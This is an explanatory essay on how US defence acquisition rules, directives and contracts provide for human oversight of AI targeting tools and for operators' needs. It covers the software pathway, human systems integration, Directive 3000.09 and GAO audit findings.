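# Human oversight and operator needs in US defence procurement rules for AI

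## How the US military buys AI systems and what their operators need

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which since 2025 has also used the name Department of War, buys AI under acts of Congress, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that covers most federal contracts, its own directives and instructions, and agreements that Congress lets it make outside the FAR. The AI it buys ranges from software that drafts documents or sorts invoices to systems that help soldiers decide what to strike. Purchases of systems that help with strike decisions have to provide for the people who operate them as well as the software.

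Human oversight is a responsible person's ability to understand, supervise, override and stop an AI system. Operator needs are whatever the user requires to do the job, such as a workable interface, a manageable workload, training and knowledge of the system's limits. Neither comes automatically with the software, so the military has to ask for both, pay for them and check that they were delivered. Most chances to do this come before the system reaches a unit.

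*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traces a hypothetical tool called "Targeting AI" through the department's rules. The tool combines optical imagery, radar and signals intelligence, and proposes targets to a human operator, who makes the final decision. It runs on local computers near the front, where connections are intermittent. The nearest public counterpart is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help identify targets for strikes, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that more than 100,000 personnel use it.

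### At the operator's screen

Suppose the tool marks a vehicle on a map as a probable rocket launcher and proposes it as a target. Maven's users also work from a digital map, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). An operator who sees only the marker has little to do except agree, but one who can open it to see the source image, its age, which sensors disagree and how often the model errs on this kind of vehicle has grounds to refuse.

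What an operator needs from a display depends on how much time there is to decide. A display that works well for a supply depot, which will still be there tomorrow, could be useless for a launcher that may move within minutes. The number of recommendations also limits the time for each one. If forty arrive in an hour, one operator has ninety seconds for each, assuming no breaks or other duties.

Stopping the tool can mean rejecting one recommendation, suspending a whole class of targets after a run of errors, or switching the tool off and returning to the older way of working. Each of these needs a control on the screen and a person with authority to use it. Switching the tool off also needs a unit that still remembers the older way. Training therefore has to come before first use. As well as the interface, it has to cover the conditions in which the model does badly, such as snow, decoys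 or a newly fitted sensor, and include practice on recommendations that are wrong. The services do hold classes. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) shows an Army major learning Maven's interface in Arlington, Virginia, but it doesn't show what the class taught about errors.

The department calls this kind of planning human systems integration (HSI), the process of designing a system around its users. *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) quotes the official definition, which has seven headings: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, habitability (the conditions in which the crew lives and works), health and safety at work, and the crew's protection and survival under attack. For the targeting tool, human factors engineering is the design of the display and controls,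 manpower is the number of operators per shift, and personnel is the skill they bring. The remaining headings cover questions such as whether the crew can keep working under attack, or for twelve hours in the shelter that houses the equipment.

Good HSI helps oversight but does not guarantee it. An interface that lets a tired operator approve a strike with one tap is easy to use, but it may make it less likely that anyone examines the recommendation closely. Conversely, a system can have a stop control that satisfies an inspector but is hard to use because it is three menus deep.

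### The layers of rules

Statute takes precedence over other procurement rules. Officials may waive many of the department's own requirements, but they may waive a statutory one only if the statute allows it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its defence supplement, the DFARS, rank below statute. Wright (2026), in *Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its Impact to Army Acquisition*, describes the FAR as the primary directive for agencies spending appropriated funds. The president ordered an overhaul of the FAR in April 2025. Both regulations prescribe clauses, which bind a company once they are in a contract it has signed.

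The Department of War's internal orders apply to its own components. Under its *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities but contains no procedures, an instruction sets policy within one senior official's field and may add general procedures, and a manual gives the detailed steps. The Secretary can also make policy by signed memorandum. To place a requirement on the public, the department must publish a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, which also contains the FAR and DFARS. A programme office (the government team that plans, buys and manages a system) may follow or ignore guidance such as guidebooks, toolkits and templates, unless an order or a contract makes it binding.

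*211.002 Policy*, a DFARS section published by the General Services Administration, makes all defence acquisition programmes subject to DoD Directive 5000.01 and DoD Instruction 5000.02, the two basic documents of the acquisition system. The section links the published regulation to the department's internal orders but places no duty on the supplier. An instruction can therefore require a programme manager to plan for operators, but the company building the tool has no obligation to carry out that plan until the manager writes it into the agreement.

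### Pathways and agreements

DoD Instruction 5000.02, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), offers programmes six acquisition pathways. The department last amended it on 8 April 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The table lists the pathways as the 2022 text describes them and adds details to the software entry from that pathway's own instruction.

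| Pathway | Purpose | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent capability | Meet an urgent need in the field | Under two years |
| Middle tier | Field a prototype, or produce proven technology quickly | Up to five years; production of proven technology starts within six months |
| Major capability | Develop complex weapon systems | Formal milestone decisions between phases |
| Software | Develop custom software, standalone or inside a weapon | First release within a year of funding, then at least yearly |
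| Business systems | Acquire systems for running the department | Set by a separate instruction |
| Services | Acquire services from contractors | Set by a separate instruction |

On every pathway, the programme manager "tailors in" documents by proposing which non-statutory ones the programme will produce. The decision authority, the official who decides whether the programme may continue, approves the list. If no statute requires a plan for operators, the programme will therefore have one only if the manager proposes it and the decision authority approves it.

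The pathway determines which reviews a programme must pass, while the type of agreement, which is chosen separately, determines what the supplier owes. In a standard contract, the contracting officer includes the clauses that the FAR and DFARS prescribe. An other transaction is an agreement to which the FAR does not generally apply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, says in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper". If the FAR prescribed a clause on human oversight, standard contracts would include it by default, but an other transaction would include one only if a government official thought of it and negotiated it.

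Congress does limit the tool. DoD may use an other transaction for a prototype only if at least one of four conditions holds:

- at least one nontraditional defence contractor (broadly, a firm that does not normally work for DoD) or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way;
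- a senior procurement executive approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

If a company wins a prototype agreement through competition and the prototype succeeds, DoD may give it the production work without a new competition, under either another "other transaction" agreement or a standard contract. GAO found that DoD's commitments under other transactions for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Officials valued being able to develop the statement of work with the contractor. But ten of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's sample planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly to see the contractor's costs more clearly.

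The military can also acquire AI without a separate agreement for it. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, point out that military AI is usually a component, which a force may acquire inside a new vehicle or as an upgrade to an old one. The department then contracts with the prime contractor, the company responsible for the whole product, and the firm that trained the model answers to that company. Any requirement for the operator's display has to reach that firm through the prime contract. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) found that some federal agencies sought out AI, while in other cases vendors introduced it. In the vendor-led cases, nobody in government may have written down a need.

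### One purchase, from need to update

The targeting tool would most likely go through the software acquisition pathway. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.87, *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), sets the steps. The Defense Acquisition University's log lists no amendment to it.

The purchase starts with a sponsor, the part of the force that wants the tool. Under a governing instruction, the sponsor oversees the drafting of a capability needs statement and later approves it. If several services have a stake, the Joint Staff also takes part, through a requirements process that replaced the slower JCIDS in January 2026. It is cheapest to provide for oversight in the needs statement. A sponsor who writes "find launchers faster" will get a different product from one who adds that the operator must be able to see the evidence and reject a target within thirty seconds.

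The sponsor and the programme manager also sign a user agreement, which commits operational users' time to the project and specifies who decides on feature trade-offs, user acceptance and readiness for deployment. The Department of Defense instruction calls for human-centred design and close work with end users throughout, so the pathway already provides fairly well for operator needs.

The programme then reaches the main review gate. Before the programme may continue, the decision authority checks for five approved documents: the needs statement, the user agreement, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. The list does not include an oversight plan or a human systems integration (HSI) plan, though any of the five documents could cover these subjects. The authority may call a meeting of the interested parties but does not have to.

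By default, the decision authority is the service's acquisition executive, who can delegate the role. In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives, each the "single accountable official" for a group of programmes, would replace programme executive officers (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives the new executives power to move money and adjust a system's features to stay on schedule. The Air Force made the switch on 4 July 2026 in a memorandum that also delegates decision authority, according to its *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

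A memorandum and two statutes govern the solicitation. Hegseth's memo of 6 March 2025, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 2025), made the software pathway the preferred route for software development. It also made two tools the default on that pathway wherever the law permits them: the commercial solutions opening, which is a competitive call for commercial products and ideas, and the other transaction. The memo forbids the services from adding guidance that restricts this default beyond what statute requires. The programme office still decides what to ask for in the solicitation. Ratanaphruks argues that if the request for proposals and the selection criteria leave out work on the user's side, bidders have little reason to include it and a price competition gives them a reason to drop it.

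At award, an agreements officer signs an other transaction, or a contracting officer signs a standard contract. Whatever the operator will need from the company has to be in that document, including training materials, test results and a record of known failures. The Department of Defense instruction directs programmes to negotiate for delivery of test results, data sets and training materials as far as practicable. It also requires the programme manager to approve any commercial software not anticipated in the intellectual property plan before it goes into the product. This requirement could reveal an AI model that the company had not announced, but it concerns licence rights, not the model's effect on the operator's job.

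Instructions govern testing, and guidance supplements them. The decision authority approves the test strategy. If the programme is on the oversight list of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, that office makes the final decision on the strategy and later judges whether the software is effective, suitable and survivable in use. Suitability includes whether ordinary units can operate and maintain the software. Lugo and Davis found the direction on testing AI explicit, but only because they counted supplementary guidance from the department's AI office. (That office, long known as the CDAO, had become the SIO by November 2026. Vincent (2026) covered the rebranding in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.) A programme office that overlooks the guidance may test an AI tool as if it gave the same answer every time, like ordinary software.

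A usable first release must reach an operational environment within a year of the first commitment of funds. The person named in the user agreement decides whether the release is ready. The programme manager must deliver it with manuals and training materials good enough to bring users and whole units to the proficiency the mission requires. If the tool is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, it must also meet DoD Directive 3000.09's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

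After that, the software gets a new release at least once a year, with updated training materials, and the sponsor and users assess each year whether it is worth its cost. An update to an AI model can change which targets it misses without changing how the screen looks, so what an operator has learned about when to distrust it may immediately be out of date. Lugo and Davis found that the rules only partly specify when a programme must check for declining performance or retrain the model.

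Purchases do not always follow this order. Maven already had users in every combatant command when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed in March 2026 that it become a programme of record, a formal programme with stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps widened its access through an enterprise licence that took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). A service that buys a licence gets a product whose display and controls are largely built already, so its remaining influence is over the licence terms, the configuration and the training.

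### Five tests of adequacy

A duty to provide for oversight or for operators can drop out at several points along this route, and five questions locate them.

1. *Does a written rule state the duty?* The kind of rule matters. A programme office can set aside a guidebook, and may be able to tailor out a document that only an instruction requires.
2. *Does the duty attach to a document or a review gate?* If not, a programme can pass every review without showing that it did the work. Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on human oversight "partial" for this reason. One analyst assigned their ratings, so they are a judgment more than a measurement, but the list of five documents at the software gate supports them.
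3. *Does the contract contain it?* Otherwise the supplier has no obligation, and a later request may cost extra.
4. *Do real operators test it?* That means people from the units that will use the tool, at the pace and workload they will face. The engineer who built it already knows which recommendations to doubt.
5. *Does somebody have the staff and authority to enforce it?* The core programme team in Lugo and Davis's account is a manager and a lead engineer, with specialists in testing, cybersecurity and contracting. They list no human factors specialist. Software programmes also report data to the Pentagon's acquisition office twice a year, but the Department of Defense instruction bars the use of those data for programme oversight.

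A requirement that passes all five may still not be worth having, because every requirement takes time to meet, and advocates of speed point to the harm done while troops lack the capability. In his memo, Hegseth blames slow software buying on the department's hardware-centred habits and concludes that "it is the Warfighter who pays the price". Lopez and Shinego, in *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*, report the department's view that late software leaves critical systems open to enemies who adapt faster. Procurement was certainly slow in the past. Goussac and Boulanin cite the F-35 fighter, which went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. If three more months of operator trials delay a tool that would have found the launchers firing on a base, the casualties in those months should be weighed against the wrong strikes that the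 trials might have prevented.

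## The view that existing defence instructions already cover human roles

The department could answer most complaints about oversight and operator needs by pointing to rules it already has. A statute requires the Secretary to manage human systems integration (HSI), a directive and several instructions assign the work to programme managers, and DoD Directive 3000.09 sets standards for autonomous weapons and the people who use them. On this view, if a targeting tool reaches a unit with a poor display and no training, someone failed to follow an existing rule. The remedy would be more staff, better-trained programme managers and stricter enforcement, because new rules would only add work for offices already behind on the old ones.

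### Planning for the people who will use a system

Section 902 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020 (Public Law 116-92) requires the Secretary to coordinate and manage human systems integration (HSI) across the department's acquisition programmes, working through the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. It covers AI only because the department acquires AI. The law places this duty only on the Secretary, so a programme manager who never writes an HSI plan has not broken it.

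Directive 5000.01 requires HSI planning to begin early in a programme's life, according to the Department of Defense's HSI web page. The page lists better performance from the whole system and lower costs over its lifetime as the aims. For the targeting tool, the crew's pay and training may well cost more over ten years than the software, so the savings from a display that lets two operators do the work of three would pay for a good deal of early design work.

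DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, dates from 2022 and is devoted to human systems integration (HSI). The Department of Defense's *HSI Body of Knowledge* (2022) lists it with the instructions on engineering, testing and product support. The instruction replaced an enclosure to an older acquisition instruction, which had already assigned the responsibilities. The programme manager plans for HSI from early on and throughout the system's life, and covers all seven HSI headings. Under human factors engineering, the manager has to avoid designs that demand excessive mental skill or lead users into mission-critical errors. Under personnel, the manager describes the people who will operate the system and tries not to require abilities they lack. For the targeting tool, that means designing for an artillery sergeant rather than the developer's data scientists.

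The service's training authorities share the job of developing options for training individuals, whole units and joint forces. These options cover maintainers and support staff as well as operators. Where appropriate, the choice among the options is based on evidence of which training works.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) requires an engineer working for the programme manager to ensure that the programme identifies human systems integration (HSI) risks and manages them throughout its life. It also calls for end users to validate features and usability often, under defined operational conditions. Major programmes and two smaller categories must cover specialty engineering, which includes HSI, in a systems engineering plan, unless the official who approves the plan waives that part. Programmes on the software pathway do not need such a plan to pass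 the main decision point.

Instruction 5000.89 governs testing, and the department also counts it among its HSI policies. Testing shows whether the earlier planning worked. It may reveal, for example, that an interface that looked clear in a design review is unreadable in a vehicle at night.

A programme still has to pass this work on to its supplier by contract, but it can use existing wording. SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out the contractor's HSI activities from design to disposal. Each mandatory statement is numbered, so a programme can pick the ones it needs, and an appendix helps fit them to DoD's acquisition pathways. The department has adopted this standard and, more recently, another for rating how ready a system is for human use. One line in a contract can therefore give the supplier detailed HSI duties, provided someone in the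 programme office knows the standard exists and includes that line.

### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The department has a separate directive for weapons with autonomous functions, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the directive's first major update. The new version added a flowchart for officials and a working group to support them. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) saw no major new limits on weapons in it, but thought it had turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow.

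The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies from design through to use, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It classifies weapons by what the operator has chosen. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Autonomous weapons include those that an operator can watch and override, which the directive terms "operator-supervised". A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so a munition that a soldier launches to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

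The directive leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained that other policies already governed cyber systems.

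Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Some of the requirements behind that phrase are quite concrete. The interface must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform;
- give transparent feedback on the system's status;
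- provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

The services must certify that they have trained operators in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Combatant commanders may use the weapon only in ways consistent with how it was designed and tested and how its operators were trained.

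The testing rules apply to every acquisition pathway, including faster ones, whether or not the operational test office oversees the programme. Tests must be realistic, assume an enemy who adapts, and include analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Changes made after initial operational testing need enough new testing to show that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more tests. For weapons, these retesting rules address updates that change a model's errors without anyone noticing.

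Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials:

1. The service or agency that wants the weapon determines whether it needs the review. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes policy, engineering, legal, AI, testing and Joint Staff representatives, advises if asked. Department guidance is supposed to require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt.
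2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within intended limits and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
3. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. By now plans are not enough. The programme must have demonstrated that the interfaces, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgment. It must also have a monitoring regime, and tests must have shown that it can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
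4. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that the weapon falls outside its approval, it goes through both reviews again.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest group. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, or when they defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In both cases the exemption covers only engaging materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not people. The last exemption is for weapons, such as some jammers, that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for interfaces, training and testing.

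In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, which covers only the review. A weapon fielded under a waiver must still have a display its crew can read and a way to turn it off, though no senior official has to check for these first.

For an autonomous weapon, the directive therefore meets most of the five tests of adequacy set out earlier. It states the duty, ties it to two reviews, requires realistic testing and names the officials who decide. It does not meet the test on contracts, because it binds only the department.

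### The Responsible AI documents and the test framework

Other documents cover AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which the department's AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The department has therefore committed in writing to stop controls for targeting tools as well as missiles.

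In May 2021 the deputy secretary set six tenets for applying the principles. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in 2022 and divided the work into 64 lines of effort, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) supplies policy and guidance, while the services and agencies do much of the work and find the people for it. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway.

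The Pathway presents Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster, because troops won't use a system they distrust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since good testing also helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). If he is right, an office that neglects operators' needs will field a worse weapon, and commanders have their own reasons to enforce the rules.

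The CDAO's 2024 framework for HSI testing of AI-enabled systems calls for evaluating the human and the AI together, with measures such as workload, usability, situational awareness and trust in the AI. For the targeting tool, the model's accuracy score would not show how many errors operators catch. To measure that, testers might insert known errors into a shift's recommendations and count how many the operators reject, then double the number of recommendations per hour and count again.

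### What binds, and what was current in December 2026

| Document | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HSI statute (section 902) | The Secretary | In force |
| Directive 5000.01 | DoD components and their programmes | In force |
| Instructions 5000.88, 5000.89 and 5000.95 | DoD components and their programmes, with some waivers | No replacement reported |
| Directive 3000.09 | DoD components; the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review | 2023 text stands; ordered rewrite overdue |
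| AI ethical principles | DoD personnel, through a Secretary's memorandum | No withdrawal reported |
| Responsible AI Pathway | DoD offices that it assigns tasks to | Still the basis for GAO's audit; partly carried out |
| HSI test framework | Nobody, because it is guidance | No withdrawal reported |
| SAE standard | A supplier whose contract includes it | Revised December 2023 |

Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy changed the emphasis of Responsible AI but did not end the programme. GAO reports that Responsible AI is now to use models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications, and that the strategy makes model objectivity a primary procurement criterion. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the strategy also directed the CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with it. These changes do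 not cancel the requirement that AI be traceable and governable, but a programme manager who starts with the newest document will find that speed is the first priority.

In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. NSPM-11 also ordered new policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

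### The evidence on execution

Much of what GAO found fits the claim that the duties exist but the department neglects them. In April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring. The department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Officials at four components said collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that period.

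GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025 about one AI use case each. All ten had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or started to, EconoTimes reports. But four respondents said none of the requirements for their case matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

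GAO cautions that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are among the department's AI projects, of which it had counted 378 by February 2026. Still, the four cases without matching requirements are some evidence against this view. Vacancies at headquarters explain unfinished guidance, but they don't explain as well why a project had no such requirement more than five years after the Secretary adopted the principles. One possible reason is that nothing obliged the project to write one into a particular document. Lugo and Davis found the same gap in the guidance on human oversight.

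The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. People who think the existing instructions only need better execution would recommend much the same. GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which would probably not have been necessary if the department reliably acted on recommendations it had accepted.

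Outsiders cannot check the senior review of autonomous weapons in the same way. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). At a briefing in January 2023, a defence official would not comment on individual weapons. In October 2023, officials were still declining to discuss which systems the review had covered, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The review may have been strict enough to discourage proposals, services may have relied on the exemptions, or reviews may have taken place in secret.

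Human Rights Watch credits the department with taking the subject seriously but considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also asks who decides when a review is required. Under the directive, the service that wants the weapon must submit it for review, so the party with the most to gain from an exemption is the first to judge whether a review is required.

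### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines ordinary words such as "operator" and "failure", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Suppose two officials watch a crew use the targeting tool with ninety seconds for each recommendation. One is satisfied, but the other thinks judgment requires opening the source image every time. The directive gives them no way to settle their disagreement. A tester can measure how many errors the crew catches but has no figure to compare the result with.

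Defenders reply that any fixed level of human judgment would be wrong for most weapons. The United States took this position at UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, where it described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every context. A ship's crew facing a dozen missiles may not have time to approve each interception, and requiring them to try could get them killed. A strike on a building that has stood for years allows hours of checking. A single standard for both would either be too strict for the ship to defend itself or loose enough to permit a careless strike on the building.

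The reply is a good reason to keep a single number out of the directive, but a weaker reason not to write a standard for each weapon. The directive already calls on officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the ethical principles. A programme could write similar requirements for human judgment before testing, specifying what operators must be able to see, how long they will have and what share of planted errors they must catch. The senior reviewers could insist on this before they approve an autonomous weapon, but semi-autonomous weapons skip that review, so whether it happens for them depends largely on the programme manager and the decision authority.

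### Whether a targeting tool is a weapon system

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets and cue them to operators, provided the operator keeps control over which ones to engage. That nearly describes the targeting tool. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, and the tool itself does not fire anything. An operator who accepts a proposal may then call on aircraft, artillery or nothing at all. The directive uses the DoD dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the equipment and personnel a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could use that definition to argue either that the tool is part of a weapon system or that it is not.

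In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) treated decision-support software as a separate concern from weapons. He asked how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the targeting recommendations of AI-enabled decision-support systems. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a larger change. In *Defining Autonomy*, it argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is now part of what makes a weapon autonomous. Treating that software as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, though he too thinks the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what they cover.

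Bringing the tool under the directive would have a limited effect. As a semi-autonomous weapon, it would have to meet the interface, training and testing requirements, but it would skip the senior review and return to the ordinary acquisition process for approval. Outside the directive, it would still come under the ethical principles and the HSI instructions, which do not include a dedicated approval step for oversight. The semi-autonomous category also assumes that the operator controls the choice of target, but an operator who approves every proposal within seconds may have that control only nominally.

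### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 also ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, but by early December there was no public report of a new version. Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that compressed testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. His letter describes the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's core policy for ensuring that these weapons work as intended and that people can stop them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his concern that a rushed revision could cause unintended harm to Americans and allies.

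A serious difficulty with relying on existing instructions is that the president has told the department to rewrite the most demanding one, which it can do without a vote in Congress. An order earlier in 2026 had already implied that the department would reassess previous restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and some members of Congress want to put the directive's requirements into law. The rewrite could also improve the present text by clearly covering targeting software or by requiring each programme to record what level of human judgment it considers appropriate and why.

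## The view that the instructions do not reach programmes and contracts

Critics of the existing instructions point to gaps such as one in the Software Acquisition Pathway, where a programme can pass its main review without documenting how an operator will stop the system. They accept that the department has written down most of the duties, but argue that few of these become required content in a programme's plans or obligations in a supplier's contract. If they are right, more staff and stricter enforcement would help less than the department's defenders expect, because an official cannot enforce a requirement that no plan or contract contains.

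### Two invented programmes

In June 2026 Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, published a test of whether a programme office can work out from the department's documents what to do when it buys AI. They used policy scenario analysis, in which an analyst invents a realistic case and applies the rules to it step by step to find where they give no guidance. Following real programmes would have taken years and required access to internal files.

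They invented two cases, the targeting tool and a flight planner that computes a fuel-efficient route from aircraft performance data, airspace restrictions and weather. Mission planners review the route before it goes to the aircrew. The flight planner serves as the control because it is conventional software that learns nothing from data. If the rules failed both programmes equally, the fault would lie with the pathway in general, whereas a failure limited to the targeting tool would have something to do with AI.

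Both programmes went through the planning phase, which runs from the choice of pathway to the review before development. The main list of rules has twenty documents, collected in November 2025, from Instruction 5000.87 and the services' own regulations to toolkits that nobody has to follow. From ten candidate problems Lugo and Davis chose five that put different kinds of strain on the rules. For each one, a worksheet recorded the circumstances, the plans the programme had to write, the relevant policy text and the likely harm if a gap remained. They then gave one of three ratings:

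- *explicit*, if the documents contain a direct mandate, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or a specific content requirement;
- *partial*, if they offer something relevant but without the detail, standards or triggers that would let different offices apply it in the same way;
- *absent*, if they offer no meaningful guidance at that point.

Guidance counted as well as orders, so an "explicit" rating does not mean that a programme office has to comply.

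| Concern | Rating | What the documents provide | What they leave to the programme office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Protection of data; early planning for rights | Origin of training data, quality of labels, control of versions |
| Testing | Explicit | A required test strategy, with AI guidance to supplement it | Finding the guidance and applying it |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security throughout the system's life; supply-chain checks | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
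| Management after fielding | Partial | Terms for monitoring and updates | Thresholds for declining performance and retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability, limits on use and disengagement | Any set section of a plan, review gate or decision criterion |

No concern was rated absent, and relevant text nearly always exists somewhere. The critics' case is therefore that a manager has to find that text and work out what it means for a particular plan, not that the department has no rules for AI.

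Some of the other gaps also affect operators. If the targeting tool proposes a school bus as a launcher and no record links the tool's release to its data and model, the programme office may be unable to determine whether an attacker exploited the code, someone poisoned the training data or a supplier's component was at fault. In that case, it can't tell operators which other proposals to distrust.

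### The missing check on oversight

Lugo and Davis found that the ethical principles, the 2021 memorandum and the Responsible AI Pathway all deal with accountability, limits on use and people's ability to intervene. But Instruction 5000.87 does not turn these policies into a required document or a standard decision criterion. The decision authority therefore has no fixed way to verify, before development starts, that the design makes supervision and override technically possible. Some managers will check anyway, but Lugo and Davis warn that others could field a targeting tool with no documented limits on its use or no explicit means of overriding it.

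At the review, the acquisition strategy might say that a human operator makes the final decision on every target. That would be true of the design, and everyone could sign it without saying whether the operator can suspend a whole class of targets, what happens to proposals already in the queue, or how anyone will notice that the tool is working in conditions it was never trained for. If those questions come up only after operators try the first release, resolving them may require rebuilding the queue and the screen.

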